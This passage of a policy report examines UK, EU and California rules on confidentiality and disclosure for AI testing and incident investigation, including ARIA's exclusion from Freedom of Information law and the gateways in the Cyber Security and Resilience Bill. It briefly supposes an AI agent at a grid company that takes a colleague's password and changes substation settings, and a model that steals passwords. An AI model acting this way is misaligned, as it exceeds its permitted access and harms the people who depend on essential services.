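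Accident investigators already deal with companies, though. The High Court accepted in 2022 that wider disclosure would slow investigations, because aviation employers would bring in their lawyers, and would lead overseas manufacturers to try to limit the damage to their reputations. Protecting evidence may therefore help investigations involving companies move somewhat faster, even if it does little to make the companies more candid.

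The people who work for the developer should get the strongest protection. Under section 133, a person does not breach a duty of confidence by giving HSSIB information it needs. A similar provision would let an engineer speak despite a confidentiality agreement. The investigator would also need to interview staff without their employer present and take care that draft reports don't identify them, since a developer may recognise an employee from a description such as "a tester on the night shift".

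Other parts of the *Health and Care Act 2022* would need changes before Parliament applied them to AI companies. Section 119 lets a person withhold anything that might incriminate them, and English law generally lets companies claim that protection too. A developer could use it to withhold the documents that explain an incident, so an AI law should limit it to individuals. The rule against naming people would also protect a chief executive who had overruled the safety team. Victims of an AI incident should be able to use the final report in a civil claim, as they can after an air crash, but the staff interviews should stay protected.

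A British Act can't control how foreign courts treat the evidence. If an American developer's engineer talks to a British investigator, a court in California could order the company to hand over its own notes of what the engineer said. The company's lawyers might therefore tell the engineer to say as little as possible.

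## ARIA: a public research body outside Freedom of Information law

The CMA, the FCA and Ofcom have to answer Freedom of Information requests, although a statutory bar lets them refuse many. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply at all to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund ambitious research that will often fail. ARIA therefore needs no exemption to refuse a request under the Act, and the person asking has nobody to appeal to.

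ARIA funds some of Britain's AI safety research. Its programmes include Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate securely with one another. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025. It spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026 and had 86 staff at the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

### Excluded by omission

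The Freedom of Information Act covers only bodies that fit one of its categories. The ICO's *Public authorities under the Freedom of Information Act* explains that Schedule 1 to the Act names some bodies and describes others in general terms, such as "government departments". Ministers can add more bodies, and the Act automatically covers companies wholly owned by the public sector. The Act covers AISI without naming it because AISI is part of the Cabinet Office.

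ARIA fits none of these categories. It is a statutory corporation rather than a company, and under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* it is not a servant or agent of the Crown, so it does not count as a department. Nobody added its name to Schedule 1. The bill therefore had no exclusion clause for opponents to delete, so they had to propose adding ARIA to the list.

ARIA's omission from the Freedom of Information Act's schedule was deliberate. A former government information lawyer notes in *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (Prospect, 2025) that adding a new public body to the schedule is routine. The drafters did add ARIA to the lists of bodies covered by the laws on public records, equality and the Parliamentary Ombudsman. They also added ARIA separately to some other Acts that take their definition of "public authority" from the Freedom of Information Act, a step that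 would have been unnecessary if that definition already included ARIA.

Ministers could bring ARIA under the Act without new primary legislation. The minister for the Cabinet Office can add a body by order if legislation established it and ministers make appointments to it, and ARIA appears to meet both conditions. An order in 2018 added the British Film Institute and the Housing Ombudsman in this way. Once a body is listed, ministers can narrow its entry, but they can remove it only if the body closes or stops meeting the conditions. A government that wants to keep a new body outside the Act therefore has good reason to exclude it from the start.

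### The argument in Parliament

The government's main argument, set out in a policy statement of March 2021, was that the exemption would spare a small body "with minimal administrative capacity" the burden of processing requests. The government modelled ARIA on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and wanted to give ARIA's programme managers similar freedom from bureaucracy.

Supporters of the bill took their figures from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Virginia Crosbie, a Conservative MP, told a Commons committee that UKRI had a team just to deal with more than 300 Freedom of Information requests a year (Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021)). That figure was a poor guide to how many ARIA would receive, because UKRI was spending roughly £8 billion a year, while the government planned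 to give ARIA £800 million over about four years. If requests rose in line with budgets, ARIA would have received seven or eight a year, though the number would probably have been higher because a new and unusual agency attracts curiosity.

Opposition members of the committee wanted to apply the Freedom of Information Act to ARIA, citing the £800 million of public money and what they called a "cronyism scandal" in government at the time (*PARLIAMENTARY DEBATE*). The Campaign for Freedom of Information argued that the exclusion was unjustified because existing exemptions already protected commercial secrets and research (Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law* (2021)). mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) noted that few public organisations are entirely outside the law, and gave the Queen and MI5 as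 examples of those that are.

The Information Commissioner's Office also objected, and briefed peers in favour of including ARIA in FOI law, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. Elizabeth Denham, the Commissioner until late 2021, called the proposal "really harmful" for the message it sent officials about transparency. Her successor, John Edwards, told MPs in 2023 that he thought such exemptions "unhealthy" and would not like them to become a trend (Markson 2023, *Information commissioner warns against ‘unhealthy’ government FOI exemptions*).

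The Commons voted down changes to ARIA's transparency rules on 7 June 2021, according to Research Professional News' *Aria bill progresses to third reading despite MPs’ concerns* (2021). The vote in the Lords was much closer. On 14 December, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones moved a one-sentence amendment to make ARIA a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act. It lost by 126 votes to 134 (UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021)). The News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will Damage Public Trust* reports that peers complained during the debate that ministers had produced no evidence that requests would overwhelm ARIA.

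Someone had already requested that evidence in May 2021, using the Freedom of Information Act to ask the business department what had informed its decision to exclude ARIA. The department refused, saying that ministers needed a safe space to develop policy. ICO's *Decision notice* (2022) ordered disclosure after the Commissioner had read the three documents containing the withheld material. It pointed to an apparent contradiction in the government's case, because DARPA has always been subject to American freedom of information law. But the notice was dated 29 April 2022, two months after the bill had become law. openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022), published after the government released its discussions, quoted experts who thought the discussions confirmed how weak the government's case was.

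The administrative argument has some merit, because even a few awkward requests can distract a small team. But the Act already lets public bodies refuse requests that would take too long to answer, and Parliament could have set a lower limit for ARIA. Because ARIA is completely excluded, it also doesn't have to answer requests that would take only minutes.

### What the public can still see

ARIA must send its accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, and ministers must lay the audited accounts and an annual report before Parliament. These documents show whether ARIA spent its money properly, but seldom why it chose one project over another. People can ask ARIA for their own personal data and can take complaints about poor administration to the Ombudsman. The National Archives should also receive any records worth keeping, normally after about 20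 years.

Anyone can ask a government department for papers it holds about ARIA. An earlier version of ARIA's *Other enquiries* web page told readers they could send such requests to the science department, which no longer exists. Ministers can demand information from ARIA to oversee it, even if ARIA owes somebody a duty of confidence, and the Freedom of Information Act applies to any copy they receive. But the public cannot make a minister ask for a document, and the department could claim the exemption for confidential information because it obtained the papers from a separate body.

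This route could work well for ARIA's agreement with AISI, which the annual report mentions in one line. AISI presumably has a copy, so a journalist could ask the Cabinet Office for it. The tribunal's reasoning about Ryanair's terms in *Derry* would make it hard for the Cabinet Office to treat the agreement's terms as information obtained from ARIA.

The Environmental Information Regulations do apply to ARIA, though ARIA was slow to accept how much they covered. On 5 August 2024, two journalists from Democracy for Sale, an investigative news site, asked who had received money under Scoping Our Planet, an ARIA project on measuring the climate. ARIA replied that this was not environmental information and repeated this after an internal review. The Commissioner disagreed, and in February 2025 ARIA released a partly redacted list of what the funded teams were due to produce.

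The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) found that ARIA had broken the 20-day time limit. It allowed ARIA to withhold technical details of two projects, whose confidentiality clauses protected work that the researchers hoped to sell. The Commissioner classed the information as environmental by accepting a fairly long chain of effects: the grants would pay for research, the research would improve climate monitoring, and better monitoring would change people's behaviour. By similar reasoning, the Regulations might cover ARIA's work on more efficient AI hardware, because data centres use a lot of electricity. It would be much harder to argue that they cover a grant for mathematical research on AI safety.

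In May 2026 the Commissioner rejected a complaint over a request for information about ARIA's research on cooling the climate. ARIA had provided the project proposals during its internal review, and ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) concluded that ARIA probably held nothing else that the request covered.

### What ARIA publishes about its AI safety funding

ARIA voluntarily publishes a good deal about its spending. Its website names the recipients of Safeguarded AI funding, and the quarterly figures from ARIA (2026) list contracts and grants worth more than £25,000. Some entries are quite specific. In early 2025, for example, ARIA (2025) listed a planned £25,000 contract, awarded without competition, for a report on organisational design for artificial general intelligence, in support of Safeguarded AI. ARIA also posts its replies to environmental requests. It numbered one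 about its duty to protect biodiversity EIR017, which suggests that it has not received many.

ARIA says much less about the reasons for its decisions. It changed the direction of part of Safeguarded AI in 2025–26, and in its annual report it explains the change only as a way to strengthen "the technical foundations and tooling" for future approaches. Taxpayers and researchers whose work depends on the programme might want to read the review behind that decision, but ARIA can decline to release it without giving a reason.

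ARIA requires board members and programme directors to declare their interests, and it publishes a register. ARIA's *Reporting and policies* explains that the register leaves out personal shareholdings, which people declare privately. A funder of AI research will naturally recruit people from AI companies, and one board member works for Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. That isn't evidence of bias, but outsiders can't use Freedom of Information law to request the papers that would show how ARIA handles such conflicts of interest.

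### Attempts to change the rule

Labour supported the 2021 amendment in opposition but has kept the exclusion in government. In July 2025 Clement-Jones reminded the science minister, Lord Vallance, of Labour's earlier support and asked whether it would now bring ARIA under the Act. Vallance, a former member of ARIA's board, said there were "no plans" to (Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025)). Two weeks later, the government repeated the argument about limited administrative capacity in a written answer (Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025)).

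Vallance told peers that ARIA had spent 300 hours on environmental requests in the past few months, about eight weeks' work for one full-time employee. Some of that time presumably went on the dispute that ARIA lost. He also said that ARIA "fully complies" with the Regulations, less than four months after the Commissioner had found a breach. When Clement-Jones raised DARPA, Vallance replied that it was a much larger organisation. Its size explains why it can handle requests, but its example also shows that freedom of information law need not stop an agency from funding risky research.

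Another peer warned that somebody could use AI to generate 100,000 requests in half an hour. The argument is stronger now than in 2021, but it applies to every public authority, so it would justify a general rule against mass requests more than an exclusion for one agency.

In July 2026 MPs gave permission to introduce a bill that would extend the Act to the royal family and household, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Leave for Bill* (2026). This is the most recent proposal in Parliament to widen the Act, and it does not mention ARIA.

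### What exclusion would mean for an AI testing body

If Parliament turned AISI into an independent body outside the Crown, the Freedom of Information Act would stop applying to it unless the new body was listed in the Act, so an oversight could leave it uncovered. The First-tier Tribunal has rejected the argument that an unlisted body is covered because it does the same work as a listed predecessor. That case concerned the Judicial College, which had replaced a listed body but was not listed itself.

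Ministers might also exclude it on purpose, to reassure developers that nobody could use the Act to make it disclose a safeguard flaw or a company's launch plans. But the Act's exemptions already protect most information of that kind, and a statutory bar would protect it more firmly. Exclusion would mostly add secrecy for papers the public has a better claim to see, such as the body's contracts, its spending, notes of its meetings with developers and drafts of its own reports.

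Exclusion would also give developers limited protection. It would remove only the duty to disclose, so the body could still publish a damaging result or pass it to another department unless a contract, the duty of confidence or another law prevented this. Requesters could still ask the Cabinet Office for its copies of the information, and the Environmental Information Regulations would probably cover figures on energy use.

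The greater loss would be independent review of refusals. Suppose testers find that a model's safeguards fail in 30% of attempts. After meeting the developer, the testing body publishes a report that mentions only "some weaknesses", and the model goes on sale. A journalist asks for the first draft and a note of the meeting. A body covered by the Act may well refuse, but the Commissioner can read both documents and order their release, as happened with the business department's papers on ARIA. A body outside the Act can refuse without this review.

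Secrecy about tests of AI models can do more harm than secrecy about research grants. If ARIA rejects a good proposal, the researchers lose time and may find another funder. If a testing body passes a dangerous model, members of the public may be hurt, and if it wrongly delays a safe one, the developer may lose a great deal of money. The developer will normally know its own results and can challenge an unfair decision in court, but customers and the wider public depend much more on being able to request information.

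ARIA's tolerance of failure is also a poor model for testing. Parliament wanted ARIA to back ideas that would probably fail, and staff who expect journalists to mock every failed project may choose safer ones. Testers don't need encouragement to take risks, and they should be more careful if they expect someone to check their work.

Parliament could instead apply the Act to only some of the testing body's information. The BBC's entry in Schedule 1 leaves out material held for journalism, art or literature, and the CMA's leaves out what it holds as a tribunal. An entry for an AI testing body could leave out methods for defeating safeguards and technical details that developers supply about unreleased models. The public could still request its contracts, spending and meeting notes, and the Commissioner could rule on disputes about whether the Act covered a document.

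## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: new gateways and AI incidents

At the end of 2026, Parliament was close to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations require organisations in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill creates information gateways for the regulators of these sectors, with new rules on who may see information about computer failures at essential services. A late government amendment added powers to investigate incidents involving AI.

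### Progress through Parliament

Ministers introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. It passed its third reading there on 16 June 2026 and went to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the official list of its stages and papers. The government tabled the AI amendment on 19 October, a week before the Lords report stage on 26 October. The Lords gave the bill its third reading on 2 November.

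MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill in June, so they could not consider the AI clause until the Lords' amendments reached them on 24 November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, so the bill was not yet law in early December. The information-sharing rules would take effect two months after Royal Assent, so even a bill passed before Christmas would not change what regulators can share until February 2027.

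### The new gateways

The government argued that new gateways were needed because regulators did not know what they could share. In its factsheet on information sharing, it said the 2018 regulations gave regulators no explicit way to send information to the science department, which was then responsible for monitoring how well those regulations worked.

Clause 18 of UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, creates a broad gateway that lets the cyber regulators share information with other public authorities and receive it from them. It covers anyone who exercises "functions of a public nature" in the UK, as well as ministers, the police and GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs. The permitted purposes are national security, dealing with crime, running the cyber rules, and helping a cyber regulator with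 any of its other legal functions.

Whoever uses this gateway may disclose only what is relevant and proportionate to the purpose. Suppose Ofgem, the energy regulator, wants to fine a company and needs its turnover to calculate the maximum fine. Ofgem can give the tax authority the company's name and explain why it is asking. It shouldn't attach a report on how an intruder got into the company's control room, because the tax authority doesn't need that to provide the turnover.

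A separate gateway to the Secretary of State is looser. A regulator can share information through it if the regulator considers that the information may help the minister assess the country's cyber resilience or make policy on cyber or national security. In the bill as introduced, the relevance and proportionality test does not apply to this gateway. Data protection law still applies, but it does little to protect a company's trade secrets. A minister could therefore receive a full incident file that Ofgem would have to trim before sending to another regulator.

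Disclosures through either gateway do not breach any duty of confidence or any other restriction, "however imposed". The clause's only exception is for material that the Investigatory Powers Act protects, such as intercepted messages. This could matter a lot to a developer considering an access agreement with AISI. Suppose the agreement promises secrecy, and AISI finds before the model's release that it steals passwords when it gets stuck. If electricity companies are about to use the model, AISI could probably tell Ofgem about the flaw without breaching the agreement, though the clause does not require it to.

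The clause also lets regulators use what they receive against the company that reported it. The Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner's Office, will supervise online services and companies that run other firms' IT. It could use an incident report in its data protection work, which can lead to a large fine, if it considers this necessary and proportionate. Healthcare staff who talk to HSSIB get much stronger protection. A company's duty to report may make up for the weaker protection, but its lawyers will probably write the report with a possible fine in mind.

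### What recipients can pass on

Clause 18 restricts onward disclosure by anyone who receives information through a gateway, but it does not stop a regulator from disclosing information it collected itself. The recipient can pass the information to the Secretary of State, GCHQ, another British public authority or a law-enforcement body, including a foreign one, for much the same purposes as before. To disclose it to anyone else, the recipient needs the consent of whoever supplied the information and of any individual or business it identifies.

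For example, if a regulator tells the NCSC about a flaw in hospital software, the NCSC can warn an NHS hospital because it is a public authority. A private clinic may not be one, so the NCSC might need consent from the regulator and the software company before passing on the same details. The NCSC would probably rely instead on GCHQ's separate powers under other laws, which the clause leaves intact.

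Clause 18's restriction on disclosure is weaker than those on the CMA and the financial regulators. The clause creates no criminal offence for an official who breaches it, and the consent rule does not let a business veto sharing within government. A developer might agree to let Ofgem see its test records and later find that several departments have them.

### Sharing with other countries

As introduced, the bill let a cyber regulator send information to a public body in any country if the regulator thought the body did similar work or work related to national security or crime. The information had to be relevant and proportionate, but the clause did not require the regulator to consider how well the foreign body protects confidential information, which the CMA must consider before using its own overseas gateways.

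In October 2026 the government committed to limiting this sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The limit allows sharing with 35 countries besides the UK.

The most likely reason for the change is that the original wording was so broad. An incident report can show where a British electricity network is weak, and the clause would have let a regulator send one to a foreign police force whose government also employs hackers. A proportionality test offers some protection, but it relies on an energy or water regulator to judge a foreign state. A list of countries removes most of the need for the regulator to make that judgement.

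The list omits Japan and Singapore, which is a drawback for AI because both have their own AI safety institutes. It also does not address the risk that most concerns developers, which is that an American agency will use a report about an American company for its own purposes. Nearly all Western developers are American, the United States is on the list, and a British regulator can do little about such use.

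The bill gives GCHQ a narrower power to warn a foreign authority when an incident is likely to have a significant effect in that authority's country. The warning must not contain confidential information or anything that might harm the security or commercial interests of a regulated company. If the October limit covers these warnings too, GCHQ would need another legal basis to warn Japan about an incident spreading to Japanese systems.

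### The AI clause

A week before the government tabled its amendment, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, including how to report near misses. The minister also said the government was drawing up plans with the NCSC, AISI and the digital department for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

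The clause lets ministers make regulations about AI incidents. These could allow the Secretary of State to carry out inspections, seize documents, test AI systems, interview people and impose fines. The government also plans to introduce duties to preserve evidence after an incident and to notify those affected. A developer that normally deletes an agent's logs after 30 days would presumably have to keep the ones investigators need.

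The company would notify those affected by an incident itself, so no official would need to use a gateway to tell them. Ofcom similarly makes platforms publish facts about themselves. The value of notification depends on how "affected" is defined. If an agent takes customer records from a water company, "affected" could mean only the water company, or every household whose records the agent copied.

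The clause leaves most such details to the regulations, which Telecompaper says will follow consultation with industry. Some of the most important details for developers concern secrecy, and the regulations ought to settle who can see a seized document, whether AISI can help with the tests, and whether the developer can check a finding before the government publishes it. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, so MPs who support the power to test but object to the secrecy rules would have to accept or reject both together.

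The powers would also belong to a minister, whereas Ofgem and the Information Commission have some independence from government. A Secretary of State investigating an American developer may be negotiating with the US government at the same time. That could affect whether a damaging finding is published, even if nobody interferes with the investigation.

### How far the clause reaches

The government calls the clause narrow and presents it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, within a bill about essential services. That purpose does not suggest a general licence for frontier models or a duty to submit every new model for testing.

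Critics think the clause could reach much further. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could each come within the bill as a "critical supplier", even if the company built its system on a model with freely downloadable weights. On this view, the government could regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, a power Parliament had hardly any time to discuss.

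A developer becomes a critical supplier only if a regulator designates it, not just because a customer uses its model. The rules are aimed at companies that supply an essential service directly and whose failure could seriously disrupt it. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers for the electricity grid might well qualify. Smith's argument is weaker for a company that published its model's weights online and has never dealt with the grid company.

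Parts of the bill also reached foreign developers before the AI clause existed. According to the explanatory notes published with the original text (UK Parliament, 2025), regulators could demand information from anyone likely to have it, including unregulated companies and people abroad. Recipients might have to create records they would not otherwise have kept, though they could withhold legally privileged material. The maximum fine under the bill is the higher of £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for some breaches, and the higher of £17 million or 4% for others. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, 4% is £800 million. Ministers could later raise the percentage to as much as 10%.

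The critics are right that the bill gives Britain power over foreign companies, but that power did not begin in October. The clause adds a minister's power to enter premises, take documents and test the system. Its trigger could be narrow, since something has to go wrong first, but the power could still be very intrusive once used. Nobody can say how narrow the trigger is until ministers publish the regulations. The government could have reduced suspicion by using the bill itself to define an AI incident and list the companies covered.

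Smith also warns that regulation could cause Britain to lose access to models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are limited evidence for the warning. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, and the figure for the more heavily regulated EU was only four percentage points higher. Developers may also fear an investigation after an accident less than a requirement to get approval before every launch.

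### An agent at an electricity company

Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity grid uses an AI agent to plan repairs. The agent runs on an American developer's model. At 10 am on a Tuesday, engineers notice that the agent has found a colleague's password and is changing settings at substations. By the time they stop it, 200,000 homes have lost power.

Under the reporting timetable that Business Quarter describes, the company must send a short notification by 10 am on Wednesday and a fuller one by 10 am on Friday. They go to its regulator, in this case Ofgem and the energy secretary acting jointly, and to the NCSC. The bill as introduced, with the October limit on overseas sharing, would allow the following disclosures:

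| Recipient | What it could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | The company's reports, and records it demands from the company or the developer | No legally privileged material |
| GCHQ, through the NCSC | The reports, and further evidence from Ofgem | The further evidence must be relevant and proportionate |
| The Secretary of State | Anything Ofgem thinks may help in assessing cyber resilience or making policy | Data protection law and the Investigatory Powers Act |
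| AISI | The agent's logs and instructions, if Ofgem wants help in understanding them | Relevant and proportionate to a permitted purpose |
| Other regulated companies | A warning about how the agent got the password | Nothing confidential, and nothing that may harm a regulated company's security or commercial interests |
| An American agency | Evidence it needs for cyber regulation, national security or a criminal case | Relevant and proportionate |
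| The public | What Ofgem or GCHQ considers necessary for people to know | Nothing that may harm a regulated company's security |

Whether Ofgem could send AISI the logs depends on why AISI wants them. Ofgem could send them so that AISI can replay the incident and explain the agent's behaviour, because that helps Ofgem do its own job. It could not send them just to improve AISI's research, unless national security or another permitted purpose applied. AISI could publish its account of the July 2026 incident fairly freely because the tests were its own, but to publish what these logs showed it would need consent from Ofgem, the grid company and probably the developer. It could still run its own tests on the public version of the model and publish the results.

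An American agency would probably get its information from Ofgem or GCHQ. CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, clearly does the kind of work that qualifies. CAISI probably qualifies too, because its tests relate to national security, although it would probably not qualify under the Enterprise Act. AISI could probably forward Ofgem's file to the FBI for a permitted purpose, because the onward-disclosure rule covers foreign law-enforcement bodies. CAISI is not a law-enforcement body, so AISI could not forward the file to it without consent, but could ask Ofgem to send it directly.

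The bill's duty to notify customers applies to data centres, online services and managed IT providers, but not to electricity networks, so it does not require the grid company to tell the 200,000 households. The planned duty to notify those affected by AI incidents could fill this gap. Until then, the households depend on Ofgem or GCHQ to inform the public, which either can do if it decides that public awareness is necessary to manage the incident or prevent another, or is otherwise in the public interest. The two bodies must first consult each other and the grid company. Ofgem can also order the company to make the announcement.

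The limits on a public announcement are looser than those on a private warning. A warning to another electricity company must leave out confidential information and anything that may harm a regulated company's commercial interests, whereas an announcement to the whole country must leave out only what may harm a regulated company's security. Ofgem could therefore tell the public that the grid company had ignored three alarms, but might have to omit this from a private warning to a competitor. The drafters may have reasoned that an announcement has to pass a public interest test first, but the difference is still strange.

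Ofgem does not have to consult the developer before naming its model. The ban on harming a regulated company's security also doesn't protect a developer that no regulator has designated as a critical supplier. Designation, which critics fear, would therefore bring developers some protection along with new duties. Officials already name models when they choose to. In the October statement, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

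A journalist who wants more than the announcement could use the Freedom of Information Act, and would probably do better to ask Ofgem than AISI. Ofgem could cite national security, crime prevention and commercial harm, but it would have to weigh the public interest for each. AISI would have received its copy of the same logs through a gateway, with a ban on passing them on. If the Commissioner followed the reasoning in *Dey*, that ban could trigger the absolute exemption in section 44, although the clause leaves other powers of disclosure intact. Anything GCHQ supplied would be exempt whether Ofgem or AISI held it.

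## The European Union and California: separate public and confidential reports

In Britain, most of the rules on AI incidents depend on regulations that ministers have not yet written. The European Union and California already have laws that make frontier developers publish some safety information and send other information to officials in confidence, much as Ofcom's transparency notices require of online platforms.

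### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), security interests, classified information, legal proceedings, and inspections and audits under the Act. Confidentiality around inspections and audits protects the regulator as well as the company, for example by keeping the AI Office's test questions secret.

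Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act keeps a company's information secret for as long as the company exists, but it doesn't require the CMA to delete it. Deletion protects better against leaks, but may leave historians and later inquiries without records.

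The duty is less absolute than the ban on disclosure by Britain's financial regulators. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 protects trade secrets subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. One exception protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest but, like the public interest defence in English law, does not oblige anyone to publish.

Authorities within the EU can still exchange information and issue warnings. Article 78 also allows them to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain might have trouble using this route for AISI because AISI is not a regulator.

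British officials usually defend secrecy as a way to keep companies cooperating. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains Article 78, instead defends it as a way to support "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities themselves. Developers have to cooperate in any case, but a national regulator is more likely to send Brussels a sensitive file if it trusts Brussels not to leak it.

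### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to late 2027 and 2028, but not the AI Office's powers over model developers.

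*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. This is much more than AISI is known to receive. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and Article 78 binds them too.

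The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objected to this power in its April comments on the draft. Logs help a company detect intruders, and other laws may require them. But the Commission has a good reason for the power, because a developer that can read the testers' questions learns what to fix and what to hide. CCIA Europe's alternative, a controlled test environment that keeps its logs, might satisfy both sides if the developer couldn't read those logs until the evaluation was over.

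Confidentiality becomes harder to maintain once the Commission moves towards a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence. If the Commission's case against OpenAI relies partly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI receives versions without Anthropic's business secrets. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for OpenAI can normally read the full file, but they can't show it to OpenAI's staff. Any of them who takes a job with OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must report it and give an assurance that they no longer have access. The CMA's confidentiality rings work in much the same way. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft from October that would also give platform and model operators access only through outside advisers.

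The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. If the Commission rejects a claim, it tells the company, which has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision to disclose the information. The decision takes effect at least a week later, which gives the company a little time to ask the EU's courts to block it. These rules cover only documents that the Commission obtains for fining proceedings, not the reports that developers routinely file.

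### A full report for Brussels and a summary for everyone else

Most of the EU's reporting rules are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that the Commission released in July. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the dangers the developer looked for, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. American secrecy rules could therefore leave gaps in that copy as well as in AISI's.

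The developer also publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards, but it must describe the test results and the safeguards in general terms.

A developer's full report might say that testers got past a model's weapons filter in 12 of 400 attempts and explain how, while the summary says only that they "occasionally" succeeded. The AI Office can compare the two and judge whether "occasionally" fairly describes a 3% success rate, but readers who see only the summary have to trust the developer.

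Developers that sign the code also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they keep documentation that the AI Office can request, including the energy used in training.

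A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice has to show by other means that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Act requires every developer to publish a summary of its training data, but the safety summary comes from the code, so a company that has not signed has no clear duty to publish one.

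### Named companies, but no named findings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv about the requests but did not say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The British government has similarly refused to give a "running commentary".

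By November the Commission was more open. Its spokesperson confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the AI Office had apparently published neither the answers nor any named findings about frontier models. It may still publish some, since four months is a short time to complete an investigation. But AISI, which has no statutory powers, published several named findings over the same period.

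A confidential reporting channel can also make officials look less informed than they are. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the blog post. The public can't tell whether the reporting system worked without knowing the dates.

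### What California makes developers publish

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it does not cover a very capable model trained with less computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. A state department must advise each year on whether the definitions are still appropriate.

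A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document developers already tend to publish with a new model, can serve as this report.

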